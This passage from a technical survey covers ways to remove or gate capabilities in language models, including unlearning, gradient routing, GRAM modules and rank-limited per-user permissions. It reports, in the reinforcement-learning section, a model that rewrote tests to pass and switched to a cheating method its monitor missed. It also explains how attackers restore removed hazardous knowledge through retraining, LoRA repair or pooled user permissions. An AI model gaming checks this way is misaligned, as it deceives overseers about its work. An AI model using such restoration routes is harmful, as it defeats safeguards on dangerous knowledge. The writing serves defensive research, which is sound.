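The new weights need no extra code to apply the ablation, but they may be easy to repair. The part removed from each matrix has low rank, so a LoRA correction can represent it exactly. It would take experiments to find out whether an attacker's training would find that correction or another way to restore the ability. If the developer has ever released an unmodified version of the model, an attacker can use that version without any training.

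### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

A capability that returns after retraining may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it afresh from the new data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that separates the two:

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of major events.
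2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining a model on the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't teach it the date of an unrelated event. If the model can then give that second date too, its weights must still have stored it, and the retraining only reversed a general tendency not to give such answers.

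This follows from a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then complete removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

To measure what came back, Deeb and Roger retrained the original model in the same way and compared the two on the unseen fifth:

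recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. In one experiment, they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and retraining still recovered much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

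The result was different when the researchers first taught the model invented facts, in this case random birthdays, through fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Unlearning studies that plant their own facts may therefore make a method look more robust than it is. The researchers also used the birthdays to check their design. A model that had never learned any of them was retrained on some and reached only 31.2% on the rest, so the retraining taught it very little about birthdays it had not seen.

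High recovery is strong evidence that a method hid the facts rather than removing them. Low recovery is weaker evidence of removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and uncovering some wouldn't uncover the others. Deeb and Roger also point out that the design doesn't suit a skill such as coding, because practice on some programs helps with others. To test a coding switch, a tester would need to know how quickly a similar model without the skill learns it from the same data.

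Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion using different methods. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study in which researchers attacked models unlearned on WMDP and found them no more robust than models with ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both approaches mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

### Whether locating a capability makes removal last

Feature ablation depends on finding where a capability resides. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing the right location also makes a change harder to reverse. They edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for certain athletes. Some edits changed only components that standard tracing methods selected for their effect on the answer. Others changed only the MLPs where the model looks up an athlete's sport. The researchers located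 these MLPs by finding the layers where a simple classifier abruptly became able to read the sport from the activations.

They then retrained the models on half of the athletes whose facts had been edited and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits based on tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues think tracing tends to find the later components that turn a stored fact into an answer. Changing those leaves the fact in the residual stream, where the model can learn another way to use it during retraining. After the tracing edits, a classifier could still read nearly all the original sports in the early layers, which supports this explanation.

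The retraining result comes from a single task with 16 or 64 athletes. On the other tasks, retraining either recovered the facts too easily or recovered nothing, regardless of where the edits were made.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, doubt that it matters much where in a model knowledge is stored when trying to remove it. They chose the location themselves so that a faulty search for it couldn't explain their results. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random tenth of the MLPs' output vectors to change, then tried to unlearn the facts by changing either that tenth or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods, changing the original tenth gave no significant advantage.

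These two results can both be right. Lee and colleagues measured how much a model forgot for a given loss of other knowledge, but didn't retrain it to see whether the facts came back. Many changes might stop a model from giving an answer, but only some of them make the answer hard to restore. Lee and colleagues' models had also learned the facts through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found can give misleading results.

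*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading, though not for every kind of fact. The researchers planted invented people's personal details in known, randomly chosen weights of two models, then measured how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that was told where the details were scored 0.915. Yet judging by the model's answers, the existing method seemed to remove the details almost as well as the simple one.

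The difference appeared after further training on other people's details. With the informed method, the model then leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers the method did no better than the best ordinary one.

Location therefore probably affects how long a removal lasts, but current methods are poor at finding the right location. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the size of an edit is a misleading guide to its durability. A small edit can be robust if it changes the weights that matter for the forgotten material, while a large one can mostly change weights that other abilities depend on.

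All these experiments concern facts, and a skill such as coding may not be stored in a comparable place. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that even memorised facts may not be very localised in ordinary models, and suggest confining sensitive material to chosen parameters during training.

### Methods that resist retraining better

The most encouraging results come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They divided a model's activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly shifted the few directions with the most variation. Many texts share those directions, so retraining on similar text quickly pushes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses is

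recovery_k ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ_k²·T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

Their method therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective, which forces the change into the smaller ones. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the weight updates in a similar way, and applied Deeb and Roger's test. The table gives the model's accuracy on the held-out questions about hacking, which was originally 57.6%.

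| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With the new method | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Combining CIR with the new method lowered the general-knowledge score on MMLU by less than half a point. Retraining brought the hazardous biology score back to only 26.4%, compared with 58.8% for the basic method. CIR accounts for most of the improvement on both subjects, and the new method adds little without it.

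This is real progress, and it makes the failures of 2024 and 2025 look less inevitable. But the evidence is limited to multiple-choice facts, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks or quantisation. Earlier defences have proved weaker than they first looked. RepNoise was designed to resist fine-tuning, but after trying enough training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a model treated with it as from the original model.

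*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a smaller gain from updating each weight matrix as a whole during training instead of adjusting every number separately. For every unlearning objective compared, this reduced how much of the removed data returned after retraining on a tenth of it.

### Updates that undo a switch by accident

Companies keep training, compressing and pruning their models after release, and any of these changes might weaken a switch. Xiao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning, and Che and colleagues cite research that found similar weaknesses after quantisation.

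The pruning and Wikipedia training in Che and colleagues' experiments reasonably approximate routine updates. Across the 65 models, the more knowledge these changes restored, the better prompt attacks tended to work, including the secret one. If an ordinary update partly restores a capability, the developer therefore has reason to suspect that prompts could have restored it too.

Runtime ablations can fail differently, because their SAE directions and thresholds describe the old model's activations. If further training moves a feature to another direction, the code will keep subtracting the old one without producing an error. The old location sometimes remains useful, as it did when Kum and colleagues zeroed their coding regions after quantisation and LoRA training, but a developer can't assume this.

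The safest procedure is to keep an unmodified copy of the model, update that copy, apply the switch again and repeat the tests. A company that hosts its own model can make this a condition of every release. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot ensure that others who update the model follow this procedure. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents could restore hazardous knowledge without knowing that someone had tried to remove it.

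## Removable parts built in during training

Unlearning requires finding a capability after training has spread it through a model's weights. A developer who controls the training can instead choose in advance which weights will hold the capability, then delete them after training. If no other weights have learned it, none of the capability remains for retraining to recover, so an attacker has to teach it to the model again.

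### Data filtering as the baseline

The simplest way to keep a capability out of a model is data filtering, which removes the relevant text before training. Researchers usually treat it as the gold standard for removal, because the model never trains on the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers increasingly use it.

Filtering training data depends on accurate labels. Training sets are far too large for people to read, so developers rely on classifiers that take little compute. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A less cautious classifier would discard less but let more hazardous text through. Filtering also gives developers no way to switch the capability on for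 deployments that need it.

### Gradient routing step by step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea behind most of the alternatives. In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the prediction error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. In simplified form, the update to a weight w is

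w ← w − η · mask(w, text) · g

where g is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 stops the weight from learning from that text.

To make a capability removable, a developer would:

1. Label the texts, or the individual words, that belong to the capability.
2. Add spare neurons to some layers and reserve them for it.
3. Train on everything, but mask the gradients on labelled text so that the reserved neurons do most of the learning.
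4. Delete the reserved neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

The whole model still takes part in every prediction, which helps when labels are missing. Once the reserved neurons have learned from labelled text, they also help predict unlabelled text on the same subject. The remaining error is then small, so training puts little pressure on the other neurons to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

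They tested the method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it had learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them were labeled, filtering was harder to reverse than routing. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

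In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the whole model, raising the prediction loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two biology examples. The prediction loss ended 0.03 above its starting point on web text and 0.18 above on biology, so the model lost only a modest amount of biology knowledge. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the reserved neurons had held knowledge beyond those words.

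### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues improved on this with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original method interrupted the error signal travelling back through chosen layers, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some of them learn from labelled text. SGTM computes all gradients normally, then blocks unwanted weight updates in every layer. It also switches off the reserved part for some ordinary text so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

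| Text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | On | All |
| Confidently labelled as ordinary | Off | All except the reserved part |

The first test was to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, the researchers left some of the Spanish text unlabeled. At every error rate they tried, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, though the resulting model was slightly worse at English.

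With a fifth of the labels missing, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. A filter with the same missing labels would have let the model learn from all of them. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

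The second test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. It compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. It measured each loss of ability as the share of training an ordinary model could have skipped and still matched the model being tested. The loss on biology was 99% for SGTM and 95% to 96% for the filters. On the neighbouring subjects, it was 38% for SGTM, 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general knowledge, SGTM lost about 5%, while the filtered models gained because they used the freed training time on other articles.

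Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. They used the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

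The full training set held roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing SGTM took about two-thirds that amount. Part of SGTM's advantage over the weak filter is probably due to its model being slightly weaker overall. When the researchers started from filtered models that were equally poor at general knowledge, SGTM and the weak filter needed about the same number of steps. The SGTM model also relearned biology faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

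A switch also requires the model to be good at the subject before the deletion, and the standard settings failed this requirement. With the reserved part still in place, the model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model that had completed 15% of its training. Enlarging the reserved part and letting biology text update some shared weights raised this to 70%. But this version also kept more of its biology ability after deletion, falling to 12% compared with about 1% under the standard settings.

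### GRAM and its modules

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) tries to make both positions work. The AI company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues described it in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. GRAM keeps the ordinary MLP in each layer as a core and adds a small MLP, or module, for each subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_1(h_in) + m_2·E_2(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

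where h_in is the layer's input, E_1 is the core and the other E's are modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In training, the label on the text sets these values. In use, the developer sets them.

On general text, the core predicts and learns. In some batches a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the core learns to work with or without modules. On text from a special subject, the core and that subject's module predict together. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core.

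In the main experiments the core learned from half of such text, although Anthropic's plain-language summary says that only the module may learn from it. This was a compromise, because in tests on children's stories, letting the core learn from special text improved the model on retained topics but made removal less effective. The researchers scored models by compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When the core never learned from special text, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on retained ones. When it always did, those scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04.

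The next table compares GRAM with other methods on the same stories. LoRA here means adapters trained on top of a model that had seen only general stories. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on a topic as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
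| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The score of 0.77 after removal is close to the 0.78 of a filtered model that had never seen the topic. Both models can still predict much of a story about aliens because most of the text is ordinary English.

### Four real subjects and seven sizes

The more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model. Its general training data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a specialised codebase. Each subject had only 40 million tokens of training data and a module of 49 million parameters, a tenth as wide as the core. The general scientific papers were in the same format as the specialist ones, so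 a module couldn't look useful just by learning how papers are laid out.

GRAM closely matched filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, averaged over five configurations (the core alone and the core with each module). Filtering needed five training runs to cover these configurations, and GRAM needed one. Retraining on 512 sequences from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, restored most of what MaxEnt had suppressed. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did. LoRA did about as well as GRAM throughout, so these results support separating the subjects during training more than they support GRAM's design.

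GRAM had a clear advantage when the researchers withheld half the labels from a 400-million-parameter version. Removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption is the likely reason for GRAM's advantage, though the researchers haven't confirmed it. A real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, which may be harder to absorb than a general shortage of labels.

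They then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and as models grew, their performance on removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's. These scores are relative, however, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

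Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but partly because the attack used the same amount of data for every model. Half a million tokens was about 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker facing a larger model could collect more data.

### Sixteen models from one training run

If each module can be on or off independently, every added module doubles the number of possible configurations:

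configurations = 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^N

for N modules. Four modules give 2^4 = 16, and filtering would need 16 training runs to produce the same set. (The GRAM paper counts the core as one of its N parts, so there the number appears as 2^(N−1).) The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 categories of dangerous knowledge, which would take 65,536 filtered runs. No developer would want that many versions, so the practical saving depends on how many combinations customers would use.

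The modules also have to work in combination, although GRAM never trains with more than one on. With all four on, the model predicted virology about as well as with the virology module alone. LoRA adapters interfered with one another when combined, and performance fell in every category. The reported tests cover the core alone, each module alone and all four together, but not the ten possible pairs and triples, which probably work too. On children's stories, going from 4 modules to 20 left general performance roughly unchanged but made removal slightly less complete.

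*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) took the idea much further by making each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles separately removable from a one-billion-parameter model. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, only a fixed, random-looking set of 100 neurons from the pool is active, determined by the article's title. Different articles' sets may overlap. Turning a set off removed most facts found only in that article and left facts that also appeared in other articles. Retraining reversed ordinary unlearning of the Harry Potter books in fewer than ten steps, but it did not restore knowledge of the books that had been removed by turning off neurons.

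This would suit a publisher who wants one article removed. Removing a capability this way would be harder, because the always-on neurons learn whatever many sources have in common, and agentic skills come from a great many sources.

### Code, tool use and persuasion

**Code.** The Lisp module is the closest GRAM comes to an agentic capability, but removing it removes only one language. The core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of other code, so the model would still be able to program. A developer could route all source code to a module, since code files are easy to label. However, code made up 15% of the training text in this experiment, compared with 0.25% for each special subject. Programming may also share a lot with mathematics, since Llama's maths score fell when Kum and colleagues deleted its coding weights. The core might therefore get worse at maths if it rarely learned from code,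 but learning from code often might leave the model able to program with the module off. No one appears to have published a test of this.

**Tool use.** Models learn to follow instructions and write structured text from nearly all their training data. They mostly learn to call tools in a particular format later, from training that the developer designs and can therefore label. That stage would be the natural place to build a removable part.

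Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, provide the closest evidence that this could work. They wanted to remove reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating. They added two sets of neurons to an already trained model, one to keep and one to delete, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. They updated only the deletable set on attempts where a monitor spotted cheating, and both sets on all other attempts. They also trained the model separately on tasks that didn't allow the cheating, which kept it working when the deletable set was off.

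In one experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles in Python and could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. When training penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat another way, on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both sets were on and almost never after the deletion. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the training when tested on a version where cheating was impossible. In a related experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from examples of multi-step coding work that included cheating. After the deletion, it never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to.

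These results are encouraging, but they show only that a propensity can be removed. Qwen3-8B can presumably still write a test that always passes. Deleting neurons added late in training can remove only what the model learned after they were added. Deleting a tool-use module built this way would return the model to its state before tool training, and a worked example in the prompt might then be enough to make it produce tool calls. When Shportko and colleagues disturbed the activations of a model that had no tool training, it sometimes named the right tool in ordinary prose.

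**Persuasion.** The forum post includes manipulation among its categories, and a developer could label manuals on manipulation. But people also try to persuade in reviews, editorials, advertisements and everyday arguments, and no label neatly separates these from text that informs. Absorption can make up for missing labels only if the target text shares something that ordinary text lacks. The experiments on people also suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts, which would remain in the core after a manipulation module was deleted.

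GRAM is also not yet an agent. The researchers measured how well it predicted text but didn't test it on tasks. They don't know how it would interact with the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn such a model into an assistant. This later training could strengthen or erode the separation. Until someone tests this combination, GRAM offers no direct evidence about switching off tool use or persuasion.

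### Objections and use in released models

Readers of *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* objected that routing reduces performance, that it may resist retraining less well than filtering, and that knowledge may spread from the reserved neurons into earlier layers. The retraining tests of SGTM and GRAM largely answer the second objection, at least for small models and limited attacks. SGTM also stops earlier layers from learning directly from labelled text, though GRAM deliberately allows some of this. The first objection remains serious because losing even 5% of training efficiency is expensive at the scale of a frontier model.

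In the discussion of the post by Roland and colleagues, someone asked whether GRAM would stay useful once models could learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that both would still help. An attacker might have to supply millions of tokens of virology in the prompt, which takes extra computing power and gives the developer of a hosted model a chance to notice. This argument is good for large bodies of knowledge, but weaker when a short hint is enough or when an agent can search for what it lacks. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt, and recommend it as one of several layers of defence.

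A developer can delete the modules before publishing the weights. Unlike a runtime ablation, this leaves users with nothing to switch back on, so they would have to retrain the model or supply the knowledge themselves.

No developer appears to have said that it uses removable modules in a released model. Anthropic describes its GRAM results as preliminary, says that none of its production models use the method, and isn't sure that any ever will.

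## One model with different permissions for different users

With GRAM, one model can offer different abilities to different users, but only if the developer plans the modules before training. A developer who has already trained a model might want to restrict it separately for each customer, so that a vetted security firm could get help with hacking while other customers could not.

AI companies already give different users different permissions, but they mostly enforce them outside the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer classifiers blocking their requests. As Vanagas and colleagues point out, each new permission of this kind requires either another filter on a model that still has the capability or another model to train, test and maintain.

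They, like Rauba and colleagues, try to put the permissions inside a single set of weights. The two teams share one member. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method with the same aim that acts on the activations instead and needs no training.

### Limiting the computation a request can use

Computer security has a principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. Rauba and colleagues apply it to language models. They define a model's privilege on a request as the set of internal computations it can carry out, and control it with three components:

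1. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its text or the user's role.
2. An allocator turns those signals into a privilege level, g.
3. An enforcer applies that level inside the model while it answers.

The enforcer works on the model's weight matrices. It replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, which is the same as a sum of simple pieces:

W(g) = b_1·a_1 + b_2·a_2 + … + b_g·a_g

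Each b is a column of B and each a is a row of A. The number of pieces, g, limits the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions its output can take. Lowering g from 10 to 4 drops pieces 5 to 10, so every direction available at g = 4 is also available at g = 10. Raising g back to 10 restores the dropped computation exactly.

Doing this to an ordinary model ruins it, because nothing in its training prepares it to work with only the first few pieces. Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, had developed the nested design to save computing power, and they solved this problem with further training. Each step runs the model at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, then minimises

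e^(−s_max)·L(g_max) + s_max + e^(−s_g)·L(g) + s_g

where L is the prediction loss and the model learns a separate value of s for each rank. For a fixed loss, the best s gives that rank a weight of 1/L. The large errors at low ranks therefore don't dominate the training.

### What lowering the rank achieved

Rauba and colleagues tested three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on three artificial tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance. At full rank, all three models scored at least 99%. At a sixteenth of full rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-1B scored between 71% and 96%, depending on the task, while Llama-3.2-1B still scored at least 96% on every task. A large cut in rank can therefore leave an ability almost unchanged. The researchers say they don't assume that any rank corresponds to a particular capability.

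Lowering the rank reduced accuracy more on harder questions, so an allocator can use a low rank for easy questions and a higher one for hard questions. One allocator started at the lowest rank and raised it whenever the model had low confidence in its answer. When Qwen2.5-0.5B had to find one string inside another, this kept 90% of the full accuracy with an average of 20% of the rank. This is a sensible way to avoid using more of the model than a request needs, but it is a poor safeguard, because a difficult question on a forbidden subject would lower the model's confidence and the allocator would then give it more capability. An allocator meant for security would need to cap the rank based on who the user is.

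The experiment closest to a capability switch lowered the rank of only selected matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, lowering the rank of a single MLP matrix usually had little effect, but a few of these changes hurt some exam subjects more than others. By searching for combinations, the researchers found settings that lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little or no loss elsewhere. They don't report testing these settings on questions the search hadn't used, a gap that Vanagas and colleagues set out to fill.

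### Separation, retention and the masking gap

Vanagas and colleagues give every matrix its own level. Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has three MLP matrices in each of 28 layers, making 84 sites. With ten levels at each site, there are 10^84 possible settings. A user's profile is one of these settings, and the developer's software applies it to every request from that user.

A good profile has to satisfy two conditions. Let acc_D(c) be the model's accuracy on the blocked subject D under profile c, and let α be the score from guessing. Separation means that accuracy is close to chance:

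acc_D(c) ≤ α + ε

Retention means that accuracy on the subjects to keep, R, falls by only a small amount from its unrestricted level:

acc_R(full) − acc_R(c) ≤ τ

The developer chooses the tolerances ε and τ.

A model could meet the first condition by giving wrong answers while still representing the right ones. Vanagas and colleagues therefore add a stricter form of separation, which applies to probes that try to read the answer from the model's activations:

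accuracy of the best probe ≤ α + δ

The masking gap is the smallest δ that satisfies this condition minus the smallest ε that satisfies the condition for the model's answers. Suppose guessing would score 25%, the restricted model scores 27%, and a probe reads the right answer 60% of the time. Then ε is 2 points, δ is 35, and the masking gap is 33, so the restriction mostly hides the knowledge. If the probe scored only 28%, the gap would be 1 point, and the knowledge would be gone as far as that kind of probe could detect.

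A small gap between the model's score and the probe's is a good result only if separation also holds. If both scored 60%, the gap would be zero even though the model still had the knowledge and was using it.

### Suppression on unseen questions

Nobody can test 10^84 settings, so the researchers first used the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each level at each site, much as Farrell and colleagues had estimated the influence of features. In a validation test, the estimates had the right sign 92% of the time but understated large effects. The researchers then measured the effects of a shortlist directly and searched for combinations.

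The search penalised any loss of more than one point on retained subjects. It did not reward pushing scores on the blocked subject below chance, because consistently avoiding the right answer requires the ability to identify it. To limit damage to fluency, it capped perplexity at 1.10 times its original value.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on the half of the questions used for the search and on the unseen half, with negative values indicating a gain.

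| Blocked subject | Fall, search half | Fall, unseen half | Original score above chance, unseen half | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 | 1.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 | 1.12 |

None of the three profiles came close to achieving separation. The model still answered about 61% of the unseen biology questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

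The profiles also were not specific to their subjects. On the unseen half, biology scores fell by 3.8 points under the biology profile, 3.9 under the chemistry profile and 3.8 under the cybersecurity profile. Chemistry scores fell by 4.5, 5.3 and 4.9 points, in the same order. A developer who used the cybersecurity profile would therefore have weakened biology and chemistry knowledge about as much as the profiles meant for those subjects did, while leaving hacking knowledge intact.

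For cybersecurity, the search found no usable profile within the fluency limit, so the table shows the least damaging candidate. This is partly because the unrestricted model answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly, which left less knowledge to suppress. Among questions that the model originally answered correctly, single changes affected cybersecurity about as much as biology, while chemistry was unusually easy to disrupt. The restrictions covered only MLPs, so they may not have affected knowledge that depends on attention.

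A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gave similarly weak results. Its unseen biology score fell by 6.1 points, but its chemistry score rose by 4.1. Neither team tested tool calls, code-writing or persuasion. Cybersecurity, the tested subject closest to agentic work, was the hardest to suppress.

### Two restrictions on one user

A developer may need to bar one user from two subjects, and the natural rule is to take the lower of the two levels at each site. For example, suppose a model has three sites, each with a full level of 10. If the profile that blocks biology is (4, 10, 10) and the one that blocks chemistry is (10, 6, 10), a user barred from both subjects gets (4, 6, 10).

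This ought to keep both subjects blocked. If lowering a level never raises accuracy, the combined profile can't do better on a subject than either profile alone:

acc_D(both) ≤ min(acc_D(first), acc_D(second))

The assumption isn't strictly true. Vanagas and colleagues changed one site at a time and measured accuracy on groups of questions, some from blocked subjects and some from retained ones. Accuracy rose in 383 of the 2,016 combinations of site, level and question group, by up to 4.3 points.

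However, the guarantee depends on the assumption only when the developer combines profiles, and in that case the assumption held fairly well. On unseen questions, adding a restriction never reversed more than 2.4 points of the original suppression, and none of these reversals was statistically significant. More often, the added restriction suppressed the subject further. This is reasonable evidence that restrictions don't undo one another, although the restrictions were weak.

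Retention has no such guarantee, because an answer depends on a threshold. Suppose the model gets a question right when its margin, the score for the correct answer minus the score for the best wrong one, is above zero. On a retained question, the margin starts at 3, and each restriction lowers it by 2:

- With the first restriction alone, the margin is 3 − 2 = 1, and the answer is right.
- With the second alone, it is also 1, and the answer is right.
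- With both, it is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong.

If every retained question had these margins, each profile would pass its test with no loss, but applying both would make every answer wrong. A developer can't rule this out from the two separate losses alone, and so has to test every combination of restrictions that a customer will receive.

Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 92 questions in college-level biology, chemistry and computer science under the biology and chemistry profiles separately, but got three of them wrong when the two profiles were combined. SmolLM2 showed a much larger loss. None of its three profiles alone changed scores in philosophy, history, law and economics by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1 points.

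Fluency also got worse. Every combination of separately chosen profiles exceeded the perplexity limit, and the perplexity ratio reached 1.37 when all three were combined in Qwen3-1.7B. A single search for one profile that blocked several subjects could stay within the limit, so the developer should run a new search for each set of restrictions instead of combining existing profiles.

### Users who pool their answers

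Two users can get around their restrictions by sharing answers. If one may ask about biology and the other may not, no setting inside the model can stop the first from passing answers to the second. At most, a developer can hope to guarantee that cooperating users can't get answers on a subject barred to both of them.

Vanagas and colleagues model cooperation between two users by taking the higher of their levels at each site. This test is cautious because users who only exchange answers may not gain everything a model with the combined levels could compute.

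Pooling can remove a restriction that both users share, depending on how the developer builds their profiles. If both users are barred from biology, but separate searches gave one the profile (4, 10, 10) and the other (10, 6, 10), the pooled setting is (10, 10, 10), which is the unrestricted model. If the developer instead always restricts biology by setting the first site to 4, users with profiles (4, 6, 10) and (4, 10, 5) pool to (4, 10, 10), and the biology restriction remains.

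In Qwen3-1.7B, the three profiles were for different subjects and mostly restricted different sites. Three of the four ways to pool them left the model completely unrestricted. A service with many customers should therefore keep one standard restriction for each subject and also test the pooled settings.

### Whether the knowledge was removed

Rauba and colleagues tried to show that lowering the rank removes a computation rather than just hiding its result. They told Pythia-1B to refuse a bracket-balancing task and write a poem about the moon instead. At ranks of 512 and above, the model's answers were near chance, but a linear probe could read the right answer from its activations. At ranks of 64 and below, the probe's accuracy was also near chance.

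This is good evidence that the model could no longer do the task. But the ranks were reduced throughout the adapted parts of the model, and by then the model also failed with an ordinary prompt. The test shows that a severe enough restriction can destroy an ability, which is much easier than removing one subject and keeping the rest.

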